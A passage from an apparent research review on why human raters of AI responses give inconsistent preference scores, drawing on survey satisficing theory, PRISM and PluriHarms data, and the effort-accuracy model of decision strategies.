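The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

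Both figures may include ratings that reflect real differences between the items. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM pairs, but the responses were identical in only 65, so some people may have given the better response a higher score. In an appendix, the researchers report a far larger PRISM count, 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (55%), and do not explain the difference. The PluriHarms figure is based on only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater correctly distinguished the prompts, giving the higher score to the one the researchers also considered more harmful.

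The other three pairs of prompts are a better test because each pair made the same request in different words. In these pairs, 16.7% of the paired scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a constructed preference, driven by the wording. Missing knowledge could also contribute, since a rater who does not know what boron does in a reactor may not realize that the two requests are equivalent. Gaps of more than 30 points were common for the reactor prompts (24%) and for prompts about reverse-engineering software (22%), but rare for a question about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied (5%).

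PRISM found 44 cases in which a person scored identical responses, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers classified each case by hand.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Real but unsettled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
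| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics or politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

In a typical constructed preference, a noncommittal response to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. Such a response can seem balanced or evasive. In one of the measurement artifacts, a rater gave a chatbot that merely repeated the user's words a 1 on one occasion and a 47 on another. The 47 suggests that the rater had not read the response. In the case of unsettled opinion, a rater gave scores of 63 and 85 to a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

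The pattern in the table is neat partly because the researchers took the kind of content into account when they chose a label, and they assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that the labels are interpretations and that they could not observe what anyone was thinking. They also selected only mismatched scores, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the mismatches, and this figure doesn't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

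Satisficing is not recorded as a separate category, so it can be mistaken for a missing opinion. One rater gave the same accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt, 89 points on one occasion and 15 on another. The researchers called this a non-attitude, but the rater may have skimmed the explanation once and read it properly the other time. Responding to a similar objection, that inattention causes the inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues write that they persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, though they give no figures. A satisficer could easily pass both tests, because obvious items take little effort.

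To see how inconsistency affects combined labels, the researchers switched to a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance in random sets of the same size

A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers treat a high ratio as a sign of unstable preferences. But a theme can contain both mild and serious requests, which a discerning rater will score far apart.

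Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, using 50 points as the cutoff. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority label for 17 prompts. The paper's headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the label for 18.6% of prompts. But drawing only from the less consistent half also changed 11 labels, so part of the effect may come from using a different group of people. The changed labels are not necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

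They also asked whether a developer could predict which raters would be inconsistent. In a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms raters, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between raters. Screening raters by background would therefore not help much. This result does not rule out satisficing, because none of the predictors measured how hard the raters worked.

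### Three hard cases

In PRISM, a user wrote "Hello", the chatbot greeted the user and offered to help, and the same rater scored this response 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Difficulty cannot explain the variation, since the exchange takes seconds to read. Ghafouri and colleagues call it a non-attitude, but the rater may have held a stable opinion, that the greeting was fine, without knowing which number means "fine". That could explain a 50 for nothing special and a 100 for nothing wrong. The 10 is harder to explain. It could be a slip, or the rater may not have bothered with the scale because nothing seemed to depend on it, which would be satisficing on an easy task, caused by low motivation. The three scores make three mismatched pairs, so this greeting may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

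A different problem arises when a rater stops reading after a fatal error. Suppose the rater has read response B, turns to A, finds the false claim in its first paragraph that landlords never have to return deposits, and picks B without reading further. If the instructions make such an error decisive, nothing in the rest of A could change the choice, so calling the shortcut satisficing would be misleading, even though survey theory's definition of optimizing would require reading to the end. If the rater instead starts with A and picks B without reading it, the choice is a guess, because B may contain the same error.

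The rater also has to be right that the error outweighs everything else in the response. Slovic describes a tendency to let the most important attribute decide a choice, which is easier to do and to justify than weighing attributes against each other. In one experiment, 67% of participants chose a road safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. A rater who rejects a long response over one wrong date may be applying a strict standard, or may be using the error as an easily justified reason to stop reading.

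Finally, a rater might read two long responses about drug interactions, check what they can, and after 20 minutes still be unable to tell which is better. The rater picks B, but if the pair came up again, they would switch about half the time, like the guessers in Converse's model. Yet this rater carried out every step and did not satisfice. If the ratings are meant to be evidence about a fact, the honest answer is "I can't tell", and a form without a tie or skip button forces the rater to guess. If the ratings are meant to record the rater's own verdict, having no preference may be a complete answer. More effort would not help this rater, but a pharmacist might quickly see which response is better.

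## Difficulty, ability and motivation

According to Krosnick, people are more likely to satisfice when a task is harder, when they are less able to do it, and when they are less motivated to do it well. His review breaks each condition into components, most of which have a counterpart in rating work.

| Condition | Krosnick's components | Likely counterpart for a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Interpreting the question and its options; retrieving and handling information in memory; the interviewer's reading pace; distractions | Long or technical responses, unclear instructions, facts to check, time limits |
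| Ability | Skill at complex mental operations; practice at thinking about the topic; ready-made judgments about it | Reading skill, knowledge of the subject, experience with the instructions |
| Motivation | Enjoyment of thinking ("need for cognition"); the topic's personal importance; belief that the questionnaire will be useful; the interviewer's behavior; fatigue | Interest in the prompt, belief that the choices matter, fatigue |

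Raters differ most from survey respondents in whether they already have a judgment to report. Someone who made up their mind about the death penalty years ago can report that opinion with almost no effort. Raters have no existing opinion about a new pair of responses, although a general preference, such as one for short responses, could serve as a substitute.

The components can also have opposite effects on satisficing. By the thousandth comparison, a rater has had a lot of practice, which should reduce satisficing, but may also be bored, which should increase it. The theory doesn't specify which effect will be larger.

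### Krosnick's formula

Krosnick proposed a relation between the three conditions in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). Roberts and colleagues give it as:

p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

Here p is the probability that a person satisfices, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. Krosnick allowed that the conditions' effects might add up, but he thought they were "more likely to be multiplicative."

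The formula is only a sketch, because difficulty and motivation have no units and the ratio can exceed 1, the maximum for a probability. The three weights also combine into a single constant, a₁/(a₂a₃), so it is impossible to tell from data whether one condition has a larger weight than another.

It makes a prediction that simple addition does not. Suppose an able person satisfices on 10% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and a less able person satisfices on 20% of easy tasks.

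| | Easy task | Hard task, if effects add | Hard task, if effects multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| More able person | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Less able person | 20% | 40% | 60% |

If the effects add, the hard task raises both people's rates by 20 percentage points. If they multiply, it triples both rates, from 10% to 30% for the more able person and from 20% to 60% for the less able person. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on the level of another. Improving any one condition would then help most where the other two are poor, which would matter to a developer with a limited budget. For example, doubling motivation would cut the less able person's rate on the hard task from 60% to 30%, but the more able person's rate on the easy task only from 10% to 5%.

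Whether a study detects the interaction depends partly on its statistical method. Several of the studies below use logistic regression, which compares odds instead of percentage points. Suppose satisficing were ten times rarer, so that the rates rose from 1% to 3% for the more able person and from 2% to 6% for the less able one. The formula would still hold exactly, but the hard task would multiply the first person's odds of satisficing by 3.06 and the second person's by 3.13, a difference that hardly any study could detect.

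### Harder questions in 548 telephone experiments

The best evidence for an interaction comes from the Gallup experiments on two-option questions, where the recency effect averaged 2.19 points. Holbrook and colleagues drew these experiments from 149 national surveys between 1995 and 2000, with an average of 853 people in each experiment. A random half of the sample heard the options in one order, and the rest heard them in reverse.

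The researchers scored each question's difficulty by its number of sentences, words per sentence and letters per word. They rescaled each measure so that the lowest value in the data was 0 and the highest was 1, then averaged the three. The recency effect grew by about 1.8 points for every 0.1 rise on this index. The effect was also 1.9 points larger when the options were full sentences than when they were single words.

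Fatigue seemed to matter too, but only in longer interviews. The effect grew by 0.03 points for each earlier question, or 1.5 points for 50 questions. The 285 experiments with no more than 20 earlier questions showed no such relationship.

Holbrook and colleagues used education as their measure of ability.

| Education | Average recency effect | Increase for each 0.1 rise in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
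| Less than high school | 2.89 points | 2.8 points |
| High school | 2.62 points | 2.1 points |
| At least some college | 0.57 points | 0.1 points |

Difficult wording had a large effect on people without college education and almost none on the rest. Holbrook and colleagues describe this as the first support for the prediction that difficulty and ability interact. Krosnick's exact formula is harder to confirm. It implies that the figures in the last column should differ between the top and bottom rows by the same factor as the averages, about five. They differ by far more, but the estimate for the college group is so imprecise that a factor of five remains possible.

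Working memory declines in old age, so the researchers expected larger effects among people aged 65 and over. The average effect was smaller in that group, at 2.07 points against 2.21 for younger people, although difficult wording did affect the older group more. Full-sentence options seemed to affect the least educated people most, but the differences between education groups were not statistically significant.

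Gallup randomized the order of the options but not the difficulty of the questions, so harder questions may have differed in other ways, such as their topics. The results can also be explained without satisficing. A person with a weak memory may listen carefully to two long options but still forget the first, and would then favor the last. We would therefore expect difficulty and ability to interact whether people can't do better or don't try to. Evidence about motivation is needed to distinguish between these explanations.

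### Is it ability or motivation?

Earlier evidence about motivation was mixed. Krosnick's review includes a 1927 study in which order effects grew as people became tired. But Krosnick and Howard Schuman found no larger order effects among people who considered a topic unimportant, had weak feelings about it or were unsure of their opinions. In one study, order effects on rating scales were no larger late in a questionnaire, and in another they did not depend on how fast the interviewer read.

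Much of the later research relies on rough proxies for both conditions. *Personality and Survey Satisficing* (Sturgis and Brunton-Smith, 2023) notes that 59 of the 64 studies of ability in the review by Roberts and colleagues used a proxy such as age or education. Sturgis and Brunton-Smith instead analyzed a British household survey in which 36,817 people had taken short tests. Participants recalled a list of ten words, repeatedly subtracted seven from a number, named as many animals as they could in a minute, and solved arithmetic problems.

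After accounting for education, age, sex and political interest, the researchers found that one extra unit on the combined ability score reduced the odds of being in the top tenth of the sample by 33% for "don't know" answers, 26% for midpoint answers and 8% for giving adjacent items the same rating. They suggest that earlier findings about ability were mixed because studies used poor proxies for it.

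Sturgis and Brunton-Smith used two personality traits, conscientiousness and agreeableness, as measures of motivation. An extra point on a seven-point scale of conscientiousness reduced the odds of unusually frequent midpoint answers by 15%, and an extra point of agreeableness reduced them by 18%. The traits were more weakly linked to "don't know" answers, and after the same adjustments neither had a significant effect on them in the household survey.

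Part of the link between midpoint answers and low conscientiousness and agreeableness could be an artifact. The average person scored about 5.5 on both traits, and the middle of the scale is 4, so someone who habitually picks the middle would appear less conscientious and agreeable than average. People with no interest in politics had nearly five times the odds of frequent "don't know" answers compared with those who were very interested, but they may simply have had fewer opinions to report.

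Other studies add to the uncertainty about ability. *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* (2024) found a correlation of 0.50 between people's ability and their errors on the most complex questionnaire items. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* followed members of one panel through several surveys and concluded that ability probably does not predict consistently poor answering, because the patterns for age and education changed from survey to survey. However, less educated people in that study did give more "don't know" answers.

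Changing the task can be more informative than comparing people. In one experiment in Krosnick's review, a strong recency effect disappeared after people had answered other questions on the same topic, presumably because the relevant information was fresh in their minds. *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions* (Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu, 2017) found that people rounded amounts of money more when questions were hard and when their ability or motivation was low, and less when they used their financial records. Using records is similar to a rater checking a fact instead of relying on memory, although people who use their records may be more careful to begin with.

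Such changes can also have small effects. In a preregistered experiment, three emotionally charged political questions increased later satisficing by about one percentage point (Anson, 2024, *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?*).

### Six surveys of the same people

If boredom with a repeated task causes satisficing, people should satisfice more when they answer the same questions repeatedly. *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2023) tested this with members of a commercial online panel in Germany. One randomly chosen group received the same six questions in each of six surveys, and another received them only in the last. The researchers also randomly varied whether the surveys came monthly or about every three months.

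Each of the six questions had two versions, and participants were randomly assigned one version of each question. For two questions, the versions listed the options in opposite orders. For another two, one version asked whether participants agreed with a statement and the other spelled out the alternatives. For the last two, only one version included a "don't know" option. The difference between the answers to the two versions was the measure of satisficing. In the first survey, for example, 78% of people said that the state should be responsible for adequate housing when that option came first, and 50% when it came last.

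The table shows these differences, in percentage points, for the 271 people who answered the questions every month and completed all six surveys.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing (order) | 28.0 | 18.0 | 21.4 | 15.5 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Trust in people (order) | 7.7 | 2.5 | −4.0 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Women in politics (agreement) | 14.9 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 8.3 | 16.8 |
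| Causes of crime (agreement) | 13.3 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 13.9 |
| Courts ("don't know") | 9.3 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Smart leaders ("don't know") | 16.6 | 19.9 | 22.4 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 10.7 |
| Average | 15.0 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 12.1 |

Apparent satisficing was common, but it did not increase when people repeated the survey. Only one of the 30 comparisons with the first survey was statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce, and it showed a decrease. In the last survey, people who had seen the questions five times before satisficed about as much as people seeing them for the first time. The length of the interval between surveys made no difference either.

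Kraemer and colleagues also found no significant effect of ability or motivation on satisficing or on how it changed with repetition. They measured ability by education and three reasoning problems, and motivation by how much people enjoy thinking. These null results contradict the theory more directly than the lack of growth in satisficing, which could have occurred because boredom and practice canceled each other out.

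However, the experiment was too small to rule out effects of a useful size. With roughly 135 people per version, most figures in the table are uncertain by 6 to 12 points in either direction. The estimate for motivation was in the predicted direction but too noisy to distinguish from no effect. Among people who saw the questions once, it implies a large difference between versions for those who least enjoyed thinking (1.13 on the log-odds scale of the regression) and almost none for those who most enjoyed it (0.14).

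The researchers acknowledge that "don't know" can also be an honest answer. A 15-minute survey once a month is also less tiring than a day of reading long responses, so the experiment is weaker evidence that tiredness is harmless than that familiarity with a task does not by itself lead to satisficing.

### The record across 141 articles

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that compared the quality of people's answers under different conditions. Difficulty had a significant effect in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it (74%), motivation in 39 of 57 (68%) and ability in 39 of 64 (61%). These counts do not show whether the effects ran in the predicted direction, so for each shortcut, the researchers also counted the results that supported the theory and those that went against it.

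| Shortcut | Articles | With an effect as predicted | With an effect in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" answers | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Same rating for different items | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Agreement with statements | 24 | 8 | 6 |

The theory best predicts order effects and "don't know" answers, both of which have counterparts in preference comparisons. It predicts the other two shortcuts little better than chance. Roberts and colleagues point out that people and cultures may differ, for reasons unrelated to effort, in how readily they agree with statements, and that researchers measure the same shortcut in different ways.

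Support for the multiplicative relation is weaker. Of the 64 articles that examined more than one condition and so could have tested for an interaction, 32 reported a significant one. (Sturgis and Brunton-Smith cite the review for a figure of one in five, which is close to 32 out of all 141 articles.) Some of the other 32 may have tested for an interaction and not reported a null result, while journals' preference for positive findings may have inflated the number of significant results. The count also gives a small study as much weight as the 548 Gallup experiments.

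### Is the theory circular?

Roberts and colleagues found circular reasoning in much of the satisficing literature. For example, a researcher might attribute a primacy effect in a survey to satisficing when the only evidence of satisficing is the primacy effect itself. When a study failed to find the expected pattern, researchers usually concluded that people had not satisficed in that setting, and rarely that the theory might be wrong.

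Defenders can reply that the theory also predicts when shortcuts will be common, but this works only if researchers define difficulty, ability and motivation in advance. For example, a finding that difficult wording had its largest effect on college graduates in the Gallup data would have counted against Krosnick's theory. Kraemer and colleagues, however, predicted that satisficing would change with repetition without saying whether it would rise through boredom or fall through familiarity. Motivation is especially open to interpretation. When two members of Roberts's team independently judged whether the same articles had measured it, they agreed 67% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

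A better approach is to measure effort separately from the answers. Oppenheimer (2009) gave students a packet of questionnaires with instructions to write "I read the instructions" somewhere on the page. One sample had 336 students who were considering a psychology degree and could be expected to take the task seriously, and another had 87 students who were not considering one. Anyone who didn't write the sentence probably hadn't read the instructions. Researchers can then check whether these people also show order effects. Roberts and colleagues report that removing people who fail these checks can make survey estimates more reliable, but only six of the 141 articles used such checks.

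Even a separate measure of effort does not explain why people made so little effort. Krosnick describes satisficing as a compromise people make to save energy. But Roberts and colleagues point out that, according to research on judgment, many shortcuts are quick and automatic, and people may not notice using them. If so, asking people to work harder might change little, because they would believe they were already being careful.

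### Three predictions for raters

In rating work, researchers can avoid this circularity by planting an error in one of two otherwise equal responses, so that they know which is better. Any attentive reader should be able to catch the error without special knowledge, as when a deadline is 14 days in one paragraph and 30 in another. Because careful readers also miss things, a fair test would also record how much of each response the rater displayed and for how long.

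Satisficing theory predicts that raters will read a smaller share of long responses than of short ones, because long responses are more difficult to compare. A researcher could test this by placing the same error in a pair of 150-word responses and a pair of 600-word responses. The prediction fails if raters read the same share of both pairs. If they spend four times as long on the longer pair but still miss the error more often, satisficing does not explain the extra misses.

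Stronger readers should choose the flawed response less often than weaker readers, and their advantage should grow with response length. The numbers from the earlier example can serve as a forecast if we halve them, because a rater who guesses still picks the better response half the time. Stronger readers' satisficing rates of 10% for short comparisons and 30% for long ones would then appear as flawed choices in 5% and 15% of comparisons. If weaker readers choose the flawed response in 10% of short comparisons, Krosnick's formula predicts 30% for long ones and simple addition predicts 20%. If the two groups do equally well at both lengths, ability in this sense does not matter.

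Testing the effect of motivation requires an experiment that randomly assigns some raters a reason to try harder. Half of the raters could work shorter shifts, or learn in detail how developers will use their choices. The theory predicts that these raters will read more and choose the flawed response less often, especially when the responses are long. The researcher must decide beforehand how to check that motivation rose, for example by asking raters how much they cared about the task. Otherwise, someone could dismiss a failed prediction by claiming that motivation never rose. If motivation rises but raters read no more and miss just as many errors, lack of motivation was not why they missed them.

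## Trading accuracy against effort

Survey satisficing theory assumes that people who save effort give worse answers. In a model from decision psychology, whether they do depends on the shortcut they use. Johnson and Payne (1985), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, examined the idea that people know several decision strategies and choose among them by weighing each one's likely accuracy against the mental effort it takes. They then worked with James Bettman, a consumer choice researcher, to test this tradeoff in simulations and experiments. If the model is right, a rater with a good shortcut could make nearly the same choices as one who weighs everything.

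### Five decision strategies

Suppose a rater has scored the two responses about the landlord and the deposit on five criteria, and the project's instructions give each criterion a weight.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Completeness | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Clarity | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Relevance | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Tone | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, compared ten strategies for choices of this form. Five are enough to show the range.

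With the weighted additive rule, the rater multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the products for each response and picks the response with the higher total. Response A wins 72 to 71. This rule uses all the information and lets a strength make up for a weakness, so Payne and colleagues treat its choice as the correct one. With the equal-weight rule, the rater adds the scores without weighting them, and A wins 37 to 35.

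A rater who follows the lexicographic rule picks the response that does best on the most important criterion and considers the next criterion only to break a tie. Here B wins on accuracy, by 8 to 6.

Elimination by aspects also starts with the most important criterion, but the rater drops only the responses that fall below a cutoff, then moves to the next criterion until one response is left. With a cutoff of 6 on every criterion, both responses meet the cutoff on accuracy, and B is eliminated on completeness.

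Simon's satisficing rule has a cutoff for each criterion. A rater who starts with response A finds that it meets every cutoff, accepts it and never looks at response B's scores.

### Counting mental operations

To compare the effort these strategies require, the researchers counted the elementary operations in each, such as reading a value, multiplying two numbers or comparing them.

| Strategy | Operations | Choice |
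|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 10 reads, 10 products, 8 sums, 1 comparison | A |
| Equal weight | 10 reads, 8 sums, 1 comparison | A |
| Lexicographic | 2 reads, 1 comparison | B |
| Elimination by aspects | 4 reads, 4 comparisons, 1 elimination | A |
| Satisficing, starting with A | 5 reads, 5 comparisons | A |

These counts assume that the rater has memorized the weights and cutoffs. In the researchers' version, people look up each weight again for each option, which doubles the reads for the weighted additive rule to 20. They also have to find the criterion with the largest weight before using the lexicographic rule.

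Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, tested whether such counts match the effort people experience. They trained seven adults to choose between job candidates using six prescribed strategies. Boxes on a screen hid the candidates' scores and opened only if the participant moved the mouse to them in the order the strategy required. From the response times, the researchers estimated that reading a value took 1.19 seconds, multiplying 2.23, adding 0.84 and comparing less than 0.1.

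At those speeds, full weighting in the example would take about 41 seconds, and deciding on accuracy alone would take about 2.5. The participants' actual times differed by a smaller ratio, partly because they had to look up the weights. For two candidates with four attributes, they averaged 33 seconds with the weighted additive rule and 18 with the lexicographic rule. For six candidates, the averages were 155 and 47 seconds.

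The number of reads alone explained 75% of the variation in response times. Counting every kind of operation, and allowing each kind to take a different amount of time, raised this to 84%. The same two measures explained only 56% and 59% of the variation in people's own ratings of effort. People can also make mistakes when they apply a careful strategy. The weighted additive rule was one of six strategies but accounted for 27% of the trials with mistakes.

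### How accurate the shortcuts are

Payne and colleagues simulated the ten strategies on thousands of random problems with two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. The attribute weights were similar in some problems and very unequal in others. Only some problems could include dominated options, which another option matches or beats on every attribute. Without dominated options, every choice involves giving something up.

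They scored each strategy by how much it improved on chance:

relative accuracy = (value of the strategy's choice − value of a random choice) / (best available value − value of a random choice)

Value here is the weighted total, so the weighted additive rule always scores 1 and random choice scores 0.

| Strategy | Average operations | Similar weights | Unequal weights | Similar weights, no dominated options | Unequal weights, no dominated options |
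|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weight | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Elimination by aspects | 82–88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Satisficing | 49–61 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

When the weights were unequal, the lexicographic rule achieved 90% of the possible improvement over chance with less than 40% of the work. When the weights were similar, adding up unweighted scores was better, as long as some options were dominated. No shortcut did well in every case, so a person who wanted accurate choices for little effort would have to switch between them.

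Simon's rule did badly, partly because of how the researchers set it up. Attribute values ranged evenly from 0 to 1,000, and the cutoff for each attribute was 300. With eight attributes, an option had only a 6% chance of passing every cutoff (0.7⁸). When no option passed, the computer picked one at random, whereas the chooser Simon described would have lowered the aspiration level.

Time limits changed the ranking of the rules. When the computer had to stop after 50 operations, the weighted additive rule's accuracy fell to between 0.12 and 0.28, because it had often evaluated only some of the options. Elimination by aspects still scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Payne and colleagues concluded that under severe time pressure, looking briefly at every option is better than examining a few closely. For a hurried rater, this would favor skimming both responses over reading only one.

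The averages cover problems with up to eight options, and shortcuts save less effort when there are few options. With two options and two attributes, the lexicographic rule took 21 operations and the weighted additive rule took 28. With eight options and eight attributes, they took 173 and 400.

For a choice between two responses, the accuracy of a shortcut can be calculated directly under simple assumptions. Suppose the differences between the responses on the five criteria are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread. If ρ is the correlation between the difference a shortcut looks at and the full weighted difference, the two methods pick the same response with probability

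1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If a rater decides on the top criterion alone, ρ is that criterion's weight divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The example weights give 4/√26, or 0.78, so the shortcut agrees with full weighting in 79% of pairs. With five equal weights, agreement drops to 65%. If a response that is better on one criterion tends to be better on the others, so that the differences on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, agreement under the example weights rises to 84%.

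The remaining disagreements mostly involve close pairs, like the one in the example, where the lexicographic rule picks B and loses only one point out of 72.

### Do people switch strategies?

Payne and colleagues also ran two small experiments to see whether people adapt as the simulation suggests they should. In the first, 16 students at Duke University made 40 choices, each among four gambles, and could win up to $9.99 from one of the gambles they chose. The computer again hid the payoffs and probabilities behind boxes so that it could record what the students looked at and in what order. The students had no time limit for half of the choices and 15 seconds for each of the others.

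Under the time limit, students opened 17 boxes instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. They also compared the gambles outcome by outcome a little more often, rather than studying one gamble at a time, though this change was only marginally significant statistically.

Students changed their approach much more clearly when one outcome was far more likely than the others, which is when the lexicographic rule is most accurate. They then relied more on comparing the gambles outcome by outcome, with or without a time limit. A wish to save effort cannot explain this change, because the shortcuts take about as many operations whether the probabilities are similar or not, so the students seem to have cared about accuracy as well.

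They also improved with practice. Under the time limit, their relative accuracy rose from 0.33 in the first half of the session to 0.63 in the second, about the same as with unlimited time.

In the second experiment, ten students had a 25-second limit. They looked at each box more briefly and perhaps more selectively, but they did not change strategy. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under pressure first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change strategy only if that is not enough. This hypothesis comes from a comparison of two small groups.

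### When the options are pages of prose

The worked example began with scores that a rater does not have. The rater has to read each response to judge its accuracy and tone. Bettman and colleagues acknowledged that by supplying all the scores and weights, they had removed the potentially difficult job of evaluating each candidate.

Reading also takes far longer than the arithmetic. Two 600-word responses take about five minutes to read, and at the estimated speeds the products, sums and comparison in the example would add about 29 seconds. A rater who decides on accuracy alone still has to read both responses, because a false claim can be anywhere. The lexicographic rule therefore saves this rater less than 10% of the total time, compared with 94% when the scores are in a list.

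Raters can also judge every criterion from one reading. Someone who reads a response to check its accuracy will notice its tone and whether it leaves anything out, so considering the other criteria takes little extra work. A rater therefore has hardly any reason to ignore them.

To save much effort, the rater has to read less, which affects judgments on some criteria more than others. A paragraph may be enough to judge tone, and a glance is enough to judge layout, but accuracy takes a full reading. In the simulation, every value took one read, so the lexicographic rule could start with the most important attribute without extra effort. With prose, the easiest criterion to judge may be one of the least important.

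Under the assumptions used above, a rater who decides on tone alone agrees with a rater who weighs all the criteria in 56% of pairs, slightly better than a coin flip. If the criteria correlate at 0.5 with one another, agreement rises to 74%. The shortcut therefore does much less harm when responses with a better tone also tend to be more accurate.

### Where the model agrees with Krosnick's theory

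The effort–accuracy model has a place for each of Krosnick's three conditions. Suppose the full strategy takes n more operations than a shortcut, each operation costs the person c, and the person values a fully accurate choice, compared with a random one, at V. If the shortcut loses a share L of that accuracy, the person does better to take it when

n × c / V > L

Here n is the difficulty of the task, a low c means high ability, and V is motivation. The left side is thus Krosnick's ratio, so both theories predict the same effects of difficulty, ability and motivation.

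Bettman and colleagues found a hint that ability affects how people choose. After using the prescribed strategies, their participants made 12 choices in any way they liked. The three who had been slowest at arithmetic looked at the information less evenly than the other four, as people do when they use shortcuts.

The right side, L, has no counterpart in Krosnick's formula. In the simulation, the lexicographic rule always saved 100 operations. With unequal weights it lost 10% of the accuracy, so the full strategy was worth the effort only for someone who valued an accurate choice at more than 1,000 operations. With similar weights and no dominated options it lost 33%, and the threshold fell to about 300. Krosnick's formula would predict the same amount of satisficing in both cases because the task is equally long. The students who adapted to the probabilities are evidence for including L.

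The two theories also differ on how behavior changes as motivation rises. Krosnick describes a continuum of thoroughness, whereas in the effort–accuracy model a person keeps the same strategy until another becomes worth more. For the problems with unequal weights and some dominated options, if a random choice takes no effort, guessing is best when the value placed on accuracy (V) is below 67 operations, the lexicographic rule is best from 67 to 1,000, and full weighting is best above 1,000. Raising V from 100 to 500 would therefore not change the best strategy. If an experiment raised raters' motivation and found no effect, they may already have been using a good shortcut, although the average across many raters with different thresholds should still change gradually.

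Simon's rule is never the best of the ten strategies in these problems. Whenever accuracy matters enough to justify the 49 operations Simon's rule takes, the lexicographic rule is better.

For preference data, the most important disagreement is over whether less effort means worse data. Survey researchers generally treat signs of satisficing as signs of poor data, but in the effort–accuracy model, a rater can do much less work and still choose the better response most of the time. Whether raters do so depends partly on their stake in choosing well. The students chose gambles they might have to play, while a rater does not use the response they pick, so V may be low unless pay or checks raise it.

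### Long lists and many choices

The closest test in survey research is the conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two options shown side by side as lists of attributes. The options might be political candidates, with a row each for party, age and education. Researchers assign the attributes at random and calculate how much each one changes, on average, the probability that people choose an option. If people stopped paying attention, these effects would shrink toward zero.

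A team of political scientists tested whether this happens when people make many choices in a row. They paid 4,921 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $1.25 each to choose between hypothetical presidential candidates 30 times. Each choice listed the candidates' party and education, along with 2 to 18 other attributes. The table shows the average effects in percentage points.

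| Attribute | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 30th choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| Education | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |

Most of the decline came right after the first choice, which suggests that people settled into a routine early. A survey of 1,613 people from another company, whose members have less experience with surveys, produced similar results.

The same team then tested longer lists, which is harder because a new attribute can change the meaning of an old one. If a table does not show a candidate's position on health care, for example, people may infer it from the candidate's party, and party will then matter less once the position appears. *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by adding attributes that people do not associate with the important ones. To find such attributes, the team asked 2,489 people to guess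 details about candidates, such as the name of their elementary school, from their party, age and positions on two issues. Five of the 16 details were unpredictable enough to use as filler.

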